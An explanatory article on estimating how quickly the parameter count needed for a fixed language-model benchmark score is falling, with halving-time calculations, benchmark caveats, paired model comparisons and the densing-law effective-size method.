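# How fast the parameter count needed for a given language-model capability is falling

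## What the rate measures and how to read it

A language model's size is its parameter count, the number of learned weights in its neural network. The size needed for a given level of performance has fallen quickly. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had passed the same mark with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of its yearly AI Index.

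Turning such comparisons into a rate means fixing a score on a benchmark (a standard test for models), finding the smallest model that reaches that score at each date, and measuring how fast that size falls. The usual unit is the halving time, which is how long it takes the parameter count needed for that score to fall by half. A halving time applies to a particular benchmark, score and class of models, and it is hard to check if any of the three is left out.

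### Parameters, tokens and kinds of model

Developers train a model on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a token counts again each time they reuse it. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives 15 trillion training tokens for Meta's Llama 3, so the version with 8 billion parameters took about 7 × 10²³ operations. A developer who shrinks a model but trains it on proportionally more text uses about the same compute, so a fall in parameter count does not by itself mean a fall in training compute.

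Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into a chat model through instruction tuning (training on example requests and replies) and reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs). Post-training can also produce a reasoning model, which writes many intermediate steps before it answers.

Comparing base models with models that have had further training can produce absurd rates. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports MMLU scores for two models of that year. The base model GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, which has 11 billion parameters and extra training on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%. Treating that difference as progress over time would imply a 16-fold reduction in parameter count in almost no time. Xiao and colleagues avoid this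 problem by testing only base models, partly because instruction-tuning data may resemble the test questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, runs its own tests only on chat versions, so the two groups' rates apply to different kinds of models.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, so it has a total count and a smaller active count. Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, so that the same parameters fit in less memory, usually with some loss of quality.

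### What the benchmarks test

MMLU has 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues showed the model up to five solved examples before each question and took as its answer the letter from A to D to which it gave the highest probability. They estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess. The three smaller versions of GPT-3, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, all scored about 25%, so a threshold near that score cannot separate models of different quality. Thresholds near the top of the scale have the same problem, because most leading models of early to mid 2024 scored between 86% and 87%, according to *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024).

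Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro as a harder successor to MMLU, with 12,032 questions in 14 fields. They removed 5,886 MMLU questions that more than four of eight small models got right, added college-level science problems, and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, which lowers the expected score from guessing to a little over 10%. The model reads five worked examples and writes out its reasoning, and a program then searches the text for the letter of its final answer. Written reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 19% on MMLU-Pro, while most models did better without it on the original MMLU. MMLU-Pro therefore depends more on reasoning, and less on stored knowledge, than MMLU does.

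GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so each counts for about half a percentage point. It includes only those questions from the larger GPQA set of 448 that both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong (*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, 2026). On the full set, experts scored 65%, and skilled non-experts scored 34% after more than half an hour per question with web access. Models have since far exceeded both scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, with 96.3%.

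The MATH benchmark consists of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, at five levels of difficulty. The model writes its final answer in a marked box, and a program checks it for an exact match, allowing for equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) reported a best score of 6.9%. They calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% if the trend at the time continued, and concluded that progress would have to come from new methods. Progress did come from new methods, and Epoch AI later described even the hardest level as close to saturation, the point where leading models bunch near the maximum. The number of parameters needed for a given score can fall because it depends on how developers train the model.

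HumanEval tests programming with 164 hand-written problems, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Each problem consists of the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest and gets credit only if its code passes the problem's automatic tests, which average 7.7 per problem. Stanford HAI considers HumanEval and MMLU saturated, so both are now more useful for studying past models than current ones.

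Composite indices combine many tests into one number. Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. Version 4.3 weighted the categories unequally. Epoch AI compared small models with leading ones using a version that included MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, but version 5.0.1 includes neither. A threshold set on this index therefore needs to specify the version.

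Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, using models that share tests to link them. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Only differences between index values are meaningful, but the scale stays usable after individual benchmarks saturate.

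Test settings affect scores on any benchmark. Anthropic reported a GPQA-Diamond score of 65% for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs. A ten-point difference can easily move a model across a threshold. Epoch AI also gives no credit for answers in the wrong format, which left Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 at 15%, worse than guessing. If strict formatting rules lower the scores of the early small models in a series more than those of later ones, the required parameter count will appear to fall faster than it did.

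### From two sizes to a halving time

Given two models that reach the same score, the halving time is:

**halving time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(old size / new size)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing ln(old size / new size) by ln 2 gives the number of halvings between the two sizes, and dividing the elapsed time by that number gives the average halving time. The ratio of PaLM's size to Phi-3-mini's is 142, which is 7.15 halvings. If the two models are 24 months apart, the halving time is 24 / 7.15, or about 3.4 months.

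The halving time is proportional to the gap in dates but depends only on the logarithm of the size ratio, so it is more sensitive to errors in dates than to errors in sizes. If the true ratio were 71 instead of 142, the halving time would rise only to 3.9 months, whereas a gap of 36 months instead of 24 would raise it to 5 months.

A halving time of *h* months means the required size falls by a factor of 2^(12/*h*) each year. The table shows this for a score that takes 100 billion parameters today.

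| Halving time | Yearly factor | Size needed after one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 months | 10.8 | 9.3 billion | 0.9 billion |
| 6 months | 4 | 25 billion | 6.3 billion |
| 12 months | 2 | 50 billion | 25 billion |

Halving times of 3.5 and 6 months sound similar, but after two years they differ by a factor of seven in the predicted size.

### Three kinds of estimate, and why a lag is not a halving time

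A paired comparison applies the formula directly to an old large model and a new small one with similar scores. A second approach converts each model's score into an effective parameter size, the parameter count that a model from a reference family (all trained by one fixed recipe) would need for the same score. A model's capability density is its effective size divided by its actual size. The "densing law" is the claim that the highest density grows exponentially. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that this density doubles about every 3.5 months, which means the size needed for a fixed score halves in the same time. A third approach fixes the hardware and measures the time between a frontier model (one of the highest-scoring models of any size) reaching a score and a model that fits on that hardware reaching it. Epoch AI puts this lag at 6 to 12 months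 for a home graphics card.

A lag and a halving time are both given in months, but they measure different things and can't be compared directly. A lag is the delay before a smaller model matches a larger one, and converting it to a halving time requires the ratio of the two models' sizes.

One pair of models from Epoch AI's data makes the difference plain. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA-Diamond, and the data list it at 1.8 trillion parameters, an outside estimate, since OpenAI did not publish the figure. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, with 14 billion, scored 33% in April 2024. The lag is about 10 months. The size ratio is about 129, or seven halvings, so the halving time is about 1.5 months. If GPT-4 had been only four times the size of Phi-3-medium, the lag would still be 10 months and the halving time would be 5. (Neither figure is worth much as an estimate of the general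 rate, since both scores are close to the 25% of a guesser.)

This conversion is impossible for most frontier models, because only that version of GPT-4 has a parameter count among the 25 frontier entries in the same data. A lag can also stay constant for years while the parameter count needed for any fixed score keeps falling, because a constant lag means only that small models and frontier models are improving at the same pace.

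### Why count parameters, and when the count misleads

Parameter count is a useful measure because it largely determines how much memory a model needs, how fast it runs and how much it costs to run. Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter at 4 bits per weight, so the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 3.8 gigabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes at 16 bits. To produce one token, the hardware running a dense model has to read every weight from memory and do about two arithmetic operations with each.

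Price is a less direct guide to how fast the required parameter count is falling. Xiao and colleagues found that the price of output at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell from $20 to $0.075 per million tokens between December 2022 and August 2024. This is faster than the decline they estimate for parameter counts, and they attribute the difference partly to better software for running models.

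Parameter count is most obviously misleading for mixture-of-experts models. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 31 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. In Epoch AI's data it scores 62% on GPQA-Diamond, while dense Qwen3 models released on the same day score 60% with 15 billion parameters and 66.8% with 33 billion. It therefore outscores a dense model with five times its active parameters but scores below one with about the same total. The tenfold gap between its two counts equals 3.4 halvings, or about a year of progress at 3.5 months per halving. Total count is the right measure for questions about memory, and active count for computation per token. If a series switches between the two, part of the rate it shows will come from the switch.

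Quantizing a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory they need to about a quarter but doesn't change the parameter count. The memory needed for a given score therefore falls faster than the number of parameters needed, at least while developers are still moving to fewer bits.

Longer answers can offset the reduction in computation from smaller models. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored 74.4% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, but Stanford HAI notes that it was nearly six times as expensive and 30 times slower. Epoch AI found that the average output length of reasoning models was growing fivefold a year. If answers grow at that rate while the parameter count needed for some score halves every 6 months, a fourfold fall in a year, the computation per answer rises by about a quarter. If the parameter count halves every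 3.5 months, the computation per answer falls by a factor of about two in a year, compared with eleven if answers stayed the same length.

Long answers also take memory, because the machine stores intermediate results for every token so far. Epoch AI estimates that these results take up about 6.6 gibibytes at 8,000 tokens and 15 at 20,000. The difference is enough memory for another 17 billion parameters at 4 bits. Xiao and colleagues suggest that as reasoning becomes more important, density should compare the number of arithmetic operations models use to answer, instead of their parameter counts.

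## Comparing an old large model with a new small one

A paired comparison needs only two published scores, two parameter counts and two dates. It goes like this:

1. Choose a benchmark and a threshold score, well above guessing and well below the maximum.
2. Find the first model to pass the threshold, and check whether a smaller model passed at about the same time.
3. Choose a later date and find the smallest model that had passed by then.
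4. Check that both scores come from the same questions, with the same prompts and scoring.
5. Divide the months between the two releases by the number of halvings between the two sizes.

The two checks are the easiest parts to skip, and skipping either can change the answer a lot.

Scoring needs checking because developers mostly test their own models. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives the example of Google's Gemini Ultra. Its launch score on MMLU came from asking the model to reason in writing before answering, which other developers did not do. Much smaller changes matter too. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) mentions that typing two hash signs before each question noticeably improved one of its models on many benchmarks. (Microsoft left the hash signs out when it produced its published scores.)

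### GPT-3, matched in 2023

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. The threshold here is GPT-3's MMLU score of 43.9%, which Hendrycks and colleagues measured that September. The elapsed time still runs from May, because the model already existed then.

In February 2023, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* the MMLU scores of a family of Meta models, including 46.9% for the version with 13 billion parameters and 35.1% for the one with 7 billion. They gave the models five solved examples from the benchmark before each question, as Hendrycks and colleagues had done with GPT-3, so the scores are comparable. LLaMA-13B scored higher than GPT-3 and is 13.5 times smaller. That reduction equals 3.75 halvings in 33 months, or one halving every 8.8 months.

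The first match by a 7-billion-parameter model came in July 2023, when *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported 45.3% for Llama 2 7B. That is a 25-fold reduction in parameters, or 4.64 halvings, in about 38 months, which gives a halving time of 8.2 months. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens, up from 1 trillion for its earlier 7-billion model, and this probably accounts for some of the ten-point gain between the two.

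Developers release models in only a few sizes, so the smallest model that passes is usually somewhat larger than it needs to be. Drawing a line between the scores of the two LLaMA models, with size on a logarithmic scale, roughly corrects for this. The line crosses 43.9% at about 11 billion parameters, which gives a halving time of 8.3 months. This is close to the halving time calculated from Llama 2 7B, so about 8 months looks reasonable for this threshold.

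It is less reasonable for other tests. On seven common-sense benchmarks with scores for both models, LLaMA-13B beats GPT-3 on five and loses narrowly on two (PIQA and OpenBookQA). On RACE, which consists of English reading-comprehension exams for Chinese school students, even LLaMA-7B beats GPT-3, scoring 61.1% to 58.4% on the middle-school questions and 46.9% to 45.5% on the high-school ones. Using RACE instead of MMLU therefore gives an earlier date for the 7-billion-parameter match, February 2023, and shortens the halving time to 7.1 months.

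These comparisons can also mislead if one model was given solved examples in its prompt and the other wasn't. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, GPT-3 scored 70.2% without examples and 77.7% with some. The LLaMA models were tested without examples, so comparing their scores with GPT-3's higher one would wrongly suggest that even LLaMA-65B, at 77.0%, had failed to match it.

Prompt format can affect scores even more than examples. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, lists 82.3% for Chinchilla and 46.8% for GPT-3 on the high-school part of RACE, but warns that the scores are not comparable because the prompt formats differed. LLaMA-65B beats Chinchilla on most common-sense tests, yet it scored 51.6% on the same questions in a setup that followed GPT-3's, so most of the 35-point gap between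 Chinchilla and GPT-3 is probably due to format.

On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the problem is instead that some papers use a filtered set of questions and others an unfiltered one. Chinchilla scored 67.0% on the unfiltered set and 55.4% on the filtered set, both without examples in the prompt. GPT-3's 64.3% is for the unfiltered set and LLaMA-13B's 56.6% is for the filtered set, so the gap of about eight points does not show that LLaMA-13B knew less trivia.

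Using third-party scores can make an apparent match between two models disappear. *Mistral-C2F* (2024) lists LLaMA-13B at 38.4% on MMLU, more than eight points below Meta's figure and well below GPT-3. The same table lists Mistral 7B about four points below its developer's figure, so the paper's test setup may produce lower scores. By contrast, *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) lists Llama 2 7B at 46.1%, within a point of Meta's result. Ideally, both scores in a comparison come from the same test setup. Otherwise, the models' original papers are the safer source, provided their methods match.

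### GPT-3.5: a match without a size ratio

GPT-3.5 powered the first version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's parameter count, so we can't calculate a halving time from a small model that matches it, even if we know when the small model did so.

Sources give different MMLU scores for GPT-3.5, so the score a small model must match is uncertain. The Llama 2 paper by Touvron and colleagues quotes OpenAI's figure of 70.0%. Microsoft measured 71.4% for a November 2023 version, and Stanford HAI uses 64.8% in its price comparison.

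Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI, scores below GPT-3.5 on all three benchmarks. The paper *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) reported 60.1% on MMLU and 30.5% on HumanEval, where OpenAI reported 48.1% for GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reported 52.2% against GPT-3.5's 57.1%, but that result used a majority vote over eight answers to each problem. Microsoft measured 46.4% without the vote.

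Phi-3-mini, which Microsoft released in April 2024 with 3.8 billion parameters, is a much better candidate. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* tests all three models with one setup, so its scores (in percent) are directly comparable:

| Benchmark | Mistral 7B | Phi-3-mini | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 61.7 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| GSM8K | 46.4 | 82.5 | 78.1 |
| MATH | 15.0 | 41.3 | 45.3 |
| HumanEval | 28.0 | 58.5 | 62.2 |
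| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 57.3 | 71.7 | 68.3 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 50.0 | 53.8 | 63.4 |
| TriviaQA | 75.2 | 64.0 | 85.8 |
| Average of 20 benchmarks | 58.9 | 69.7 | 72.8 |

Microsoft says that Phi-3-mini "rivals" GPT-3.5, and that seems fair. It is ahead on only five of the 20 benchmarks, but it is within a few points on most of the others. Whether it matches GPT-3.5 on MMLU depends on which GPT-3.5 score sets the threshold. Phi-3-mini passes if the threshold is 64.8%, but fails if it is 70.0% or 71.4%. The smallest model in Microsoft's table that passes the higher thresholds is Phi-3-small, which scores 75.7% and has 7 billion parameters, roughly twice as many as Phi-3-mini.

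Trivia is the clear exception. On TriviaQA, Phi-3-mini scores nearly 22 points below GPT-3.5 and 11 below Mistral 7B, a model it beats on nearly everything else. Microsoft says Phi-3-mini is too small to store much factual knowledge and suggests giving it a search engine. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Phi-3-small has nearly twice as many parameters and does worse still, at 58.1%. Microsoft also chose the training data to favor reasoning over facts, removing items such as the result of a particular football match to leave more of the model's capacity for reasoning.

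If Phi-3-mini counts as a match for GPT-3.5, the match came 17 months after ChatGPT's launch. Calculating a halving time from this means guessing GPT-3.5's size, which can't be determined from the benchmark scores. The halving time would be 3.1 months if GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters, like GPT-3, and 7.1 months if it had 20 billion.

### How the starting model decides the answer

The 142-fold fall from PaLM to Phi-3-mini, quoted at the start, uses published sizes for both models. But PaLM is a flawed starting point because it was not the smallest model to pass 60% in 2022. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which came out in March 2022, shortly before PaLM, reports that Chinchilla scored 67.6% with 70 billion parameters. The LLaMA paper by Touvron and colleagues lists 67.5% for Chinchilla and 69.3% for PaLM.

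Parameter count falls about 18-fold from Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini, or 4.2 halvings in 25 months. This gives a halving time of 5.9 months, instead of 3.4 months when starting from PaLM. Almost three of the seven halvings in the AI Index figure come from the difference in size between PaLM and Chinchilla, which were released within weeks of each other.

Other starting points give other answers. All the rows below end with Phi-3-mini in April 2024:

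| Starting model | Parameters | Released | MMLU score | Reduction | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 280 billion | December 2021 | 60.0% | 74-fold | 4.5 months |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | March 2022 | 67.6% | 18-fold | 5.9 months |
| PaLM | 540 billion | April 2022 | 69.3% | 142-fold | 3.4 months |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | February 2023 | 63.4% | 17-fold | 3.4 months |

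Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, scored exactly 60.0%, so it fails a threshold of "above 60%" but passes one of "at least 60%". If it passes, it is the first model in the table to do so, and following "start with the first model to pass" literally gives 4.5 months. But Gopher was much larger than its score required. A few months later, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute and got a better model at a quarter of the size. This is why the procedure includes a search for smaller models released at about the same time.

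Only PaLM should be ruled out as a starting point, because a smaller model had already passed 60%. LLaMA-65B is easier to defend, since it was the smallest model in the AI Index chart to have passed by February 2023 and Chinchilla was only slightly larger. The size needed for 60% barely changed in the 11 months between Chinchilla and LLaMA-65B, then fell 17-fold in the next 14. That could be a real acceleration, or it may be that few developers were trying to build small models in 2022. There are too few models to tell which, and I would not put much weight on either halving time, 3.4 or 5.9 months, alone.

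Phi-3-mini's score also needs checking, because Phi-3-mini is a chat model while Chinchilla is a base model, and instruction tuning alone can raise an MMLU score. When Touvron and colleagues briefly tuned LLaMA-65B on instructions, its score rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. Subtracting the same 5.5 points from Phi-3-mini's score would leave about 63%. That is still above the threshold, so the 18-fold figure holds, though it would not if the threshold were Chinchilla's own score of 67.6%.

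The rate also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 55%, Microsoft's Phi-2 qualifies with a score of 56.3%. It has 2.7 billion parameters, making it 26 times smaller than Chinchilla, and came out 21 months later, in December 2023. The halving time drops from 5.9 months to 4.5, with the same benchmark and starting model.

### Pairs only a few months apart

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the densing law by comparing two models. Mistral 7B came out on September 27, 2023, and MiniCPM-2.4B, from a team that overlaps with theirs, followed on February 1, 2024. They describe the newer model's performance as comparable or better. It has about 35% of the parameters and came out four months later, which implies a halving time of 2.6 months, shorter than the 3.5 months of the published law.

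The gap is so short that the halving time depends heavily on the release dates. It would have been 3.3 months if MiniCPM had come out a month later, and 2.0 months if it had come out a month earlier. The two models also come from developers with different data and aims, and four months is too short for such differences to average out.

Jiang and colleagues estimated that a Llama 2 model would have to be more than three times the size of Mistral 7B to match it on reasoning, comprehension and MMLU, but only 1.9 times the size to match it on factual knowledge. Llama 2 was then just over two months old, so it makes more sense to attribute the gap to Mistral AI having better methods than Meta that summer than to a trend. As a trend, it would be even more extreme than the previous result, with the required parameter count halving about every 1.5 months for reasoning and every 2.5 months for knowledge.

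### GPT-4o and the "450-fold" figure

In a more recent comparison, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz sets OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, against Gemma 4 E4B, a model for phones that Google released in April 2026. By his figures, the parameter count needed for the same score on HumanEval fell 450-fold in 23 months, from 1.8 trillion to 4 billion. If those figures are right, the count halved 8.8 times, or once every 2.6 months.

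The claim about performance is plausible. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page lists E4B at 58.6% on GPQA-Diamond, and OpenAI reported 53.6% on GPQA for GPT-4o at its launch. On MMLU-Pro, E4B scores slightly lower, at 69.4% against the 72.6% that Wang and colleagues measured for GPT-4o. But Google's scores are for E4B in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so the smaller model reaches these scores partly by writing more.

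The 1.8 trillion parameter figure for GPT-4o is the weak point of the comparison, because OpenAI has not published the model's size and Tunguz gives no source. The figure equals the outside estimate in Epoch AI's data for the original GPT-4, which is a different model.

The 4 billion figure is also only a partial count. Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*, describes it as an "effective" footprint while the model runs, which is unrelated to the effective parameter size in the densing law. A reference sheet at cheatsheets.zip lists E4B's weights as taking up 15 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which implies about 7.5 billion stored parameters.

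The table shows how the halving time depends on these two numbers. The 200 billion figure is only an example of a smaller guess for GPT-4o's parameter count.

| Assumed size of GPT-4o | Count used for E4B | Reduction | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 trillion | 4 billion | 450-fold | 2.6 months |
| 1.8 trillion | 7.5 billion | 240-fold | 2.9 months |
| 200 billion | 4 billion | 50-fold | 4.1 months |
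| 200 billion | 7.5 billion | 27-fold | 4.9 months |

The guess about GPT-4o's parameter count affects the comparison far more than which count is used for E4B. HumanEval is also a poor basis for the comparison because it is saturated.

Google's own results allow a better comparison, because the sizes of both models are known. Gemma 3 27B, from March 2025, scored 42.4% on GPQA-Diamond. Thirteen months later, Gemma 4 E2B, the smaller version of E4B, scored 43.4%. Its weights take up 9.6 gigabytes, or about 4.8 billion parameters, so the reduction is 5.6-fold and the halving time is 5.2 months. On MMLU-Pro, E2B scores below Gemma 3's 67.6%, and E4B is the smallest model that matches it, which gives a halving time of 7.0 months. Using Google's "effective" parameter counts instead would shorten the two halving times to 3.5 and 4.7 months. Both pairs still compare a new model that reasons at length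 with an older one that does not, so part of the fall in size reflects longer answers.

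## Converting a benchmark score into an effective parameter count

A paired comparison works only when two models have nearly equal scores, and its result depends heavily on which two are chosen. Xiao and colleagues instead compare every model with the same family of reference models, so each model gets its own effective parameter count even if no other model matched its score.

Suppose a function f gives the score that a reference model with any number of parameters would reach. Running f backwards from another model's score S gives that model's effective parameter size, f⁻¹(S), and dividing this by its actual parameter count N gives its capability density, which the paper calls "capacity density":

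**ρ = f⁻¹(S) / N**

Xiao and colleagues estimate a density below 0.1 for Meta's first LLaMA models and about 3 for Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B. A reference model could therefore match a LLaMA model with less than a tenth of its parameters, but would need about 27 billion parameters to match Gemma 2 9B. Nearly all the work and uncertainty in calculating density is in estimating f.

### Why the method takes two steps

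Training reference models of several sizes and fitting a curve to their test scores gives a usable estimate of f only if the models are large enough. Small models mostly score near chance, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, measured how badly it can fail. They used Delphi, a series of models that differ in size and training compute, and tried to predict the score of the largest on GSM8K. That model took 10²³ operations to train and scored 25.9%. A standard curve through the scores of models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations gave a prediction 13 points too low. Adding models with up to 10²² operations hardly helped, and the prediction was still 12 points too low.

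Xiao and colleagues get around this by using loss, which keeps falling smoothly as models grow, even while their scores stay at chance. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct text, so lower is better. They first estimate a reference model's loss from its size, then estimate its score from that loss.

### Step one: from size to loss

The formula for the first step is:

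**L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)**

L is the loss, N the parameter count and D the number of training tokens. The coefficients a, α, b and β come from fitting the formula to measured losses. The first term shrinks as the model gets larger and the second as it trains on more text.

The loss covers only the answer, given the question, because predicting the wording of an exam question has little to do with answering it. In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single letter, and the loss on one token is unstable. The loss on the text of the correct option is steadier but ignores the wrong options. Xiao and colleagues therefore give the model the question with all its options and measure the loss on a written analysis that ends with the correct letter. For mathematics and other multi-step problems, they measure it on the steps and the final answer together.

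Most benchmarks don't include written reasoning, so the researchers had GPT-4o write it for every test question. The loss L therefore measures how well a model predicts GPT-4o's explanations. The resulting bias has a limited effect, because the loss is used only to link the reference models' sizes to their scores. For the models being evaluated, the calculation uses only their scores.

The six models for this step have about 5, 31, 106, 245, 477 and 828 million parameters. Xiao and colleagues trained them on the text collection used to train MiniCPM-3-4B, with 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. The largest run therefore trained the 828-million-parameter model on about 50 billion tokens.

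### Step two: from loss to score

The second formula is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends:

**S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d**

Here d is the score from guessing, c + d is the highest possible score, and l is the loss at which the score is halfway between them. The coefficient γ sets the steepness and is negative because scores fall as loss rises.

Most of the six small models score no better than chance, so they can't be used here. Xiao and colleagues instead use better-trained MiniCPM-3 models, from 0.5 billion to tens of billions of parameters, along with checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). These models share a vocabulary with the six small ones but were not always trained on the same data. The method therefore assumes that two models with the same loss will get the same score, however they reached that loss.

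Running both formulas backwards turns a score into a size:

**L̂ = l − (1/γ) × ln(c / (S − d) − 1)**

**N̂ = ((L̂ − bD₀^(−β)) / a)^(−1/α)**

L̂ is the loss that the score implies, and N̂ is the effective parameter size. Loss depends on training tokens as well as size, so Xiao and colleagues fix the number of tokens, D₀, at 1 trillion. The reducible loss, L̂ − bD₀^(−β), is the part of the loss that a larger reference model could still remove with the same training text.

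### A worked example

Xiao and colleagues plot their fitted curves but don't list the coefficients in the text, so this example uses invented ones. With N in billions and D in trillions, let a = 0.4, α = 0.3, b = 0.2 and β = 0.3. For the sigmoid, let c = 0.65, d = 0.25, l = 0.45 and γ = −10. These sigmoid values suit a four-option test with a ceiling of 90%. A model with 4 billion parameters scores 65%.

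1. Convert the score to a loss. 0.65 / (0.65 − 0.25) − 1 is 0.625, and its logarithm is −0.47, so L̂ = 0.45 − 0.047 = 0.403.
2. Subtract the part that depends on training tokens. At 1 trillion tokens it is 0.2, which leaves a reducible loss of 0.203.
3. Convert the reducible loss to a size. (0.203 / 0.4)^(−1/0.3) is 9.6, so the effective parameter size is 9.6 billion.
4. Divide by the actual size. 9.6 / 4 gives a density of 2.4.

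The same steps for higher scores, still with the invented coefficients, give:

| Score | Reducible loss | Effective parameter size | Density of a 4-billion model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 0.203 | 9.6 billion | 2.4 |
| 70% | 0.169 | 17.7 billion | 4.4 |
| 75% | 0.130 | 42.8 billion | 10.7 |
| 80% | 0.080 | 218 billion | 54.5 |
| 84% | 0.021 | 17 trillion | 4,300 |

Raising the score from 65% to 70% less than doubles the effective size, while raising it from 75% to 80% multiplies it by five. Values near the top of the table are not meaningful, because the effective size becomes infinite at a score of about 85.1%. No reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens can get its loss below 0.2, however large it is, so the formula has no solution for higher scores, even though the test's ceiling is 90%.

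Xiao and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks continually because models will soon do well on the existing tests. This means dropping a benchmark well before the best models reach its ceiling, since otherwise a few very high scores can dominate the trend.

### How errors grow in the conversion

The effective size is proportional to the reducible loss raised to the power −1/α, so when α is small, a small change in loss produces a large change in effective size. The table shows how much the effective size grows for a given cut in reducible loss. The exponent 0.076 is a 2020 estimate by Kaplan and colleagues for the loss on ordinary text, as quoted in *Information Capacity* (2025).

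| Exponent α | 5% cut in reducible loss | 10% cut | 20% cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.19 times | 1.42 times | 2.10 times |
| 0.1 | 1.67 times | 2.87 times | 9.31 times |
| 0.076 | 1.96 times | 4.00 times | 18.8 times |

If the conversion overstated every model's effective size by 50%, all the densities would be too high by the same factor, and they would still double in the same time. But an error in α would change the measured doubling time, because it changes the ratio between one model's effective size and another's. For models of equal actual size, the measured doubling time is proportional to α if the other coefficients stay the same. The same benchmark scores that give a doubling time of 3.5 months with α = 0.3 would give 2.3 months with α = 0.2.

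Errors in the scores also affect the effective size, especially for better models. In the worked example, one extra point raises the effective size by 12% at a score of 65% and by 75% at a score of 80%. If density doubles every 3.5 months, a 75% increase equals nearly three months of progress. Xiao and colleagues take scores from the developers' own reports where they can, so the differences in test settings that make paired comparisons unreliable also affect densities.

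In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) used a similar conversion to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores on 1,400 factual questions. Li fitted a line between score and the logarithm of parameter count for 89 open-weight models, then used it to convert the closed models' scores into parameter counts. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters.

*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan, 2026) reran the analysis and found two problems. The test deducted points for wrong answers, but Li's code raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero, which mostly raised small models' scores. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers in the answer key. Fixing both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters.

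Much of that drop comes from a change in the line's slope. In the original fit, ten more points on the test multiplied the estimated size by 4.8. After Sturgeon and Chan removed the floor at zero, ten points multiplied it by only 2.3. Changing how the test scored small models therefore greatly changed the estimated sizes of the biggest ones. Li replied with estimates for GPT-5.5 under other scoring and calibration choices, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and agreed that a single number was not justified.

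### Extrapolating from models under 1 billion parameters

The largest model in step one of the densing law's method has 0.8 billion parameters, so every effective size above that is extrapolated from the fitted curve. A reference model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens would take about 240 times as much training compute as the largest run used in the fit.

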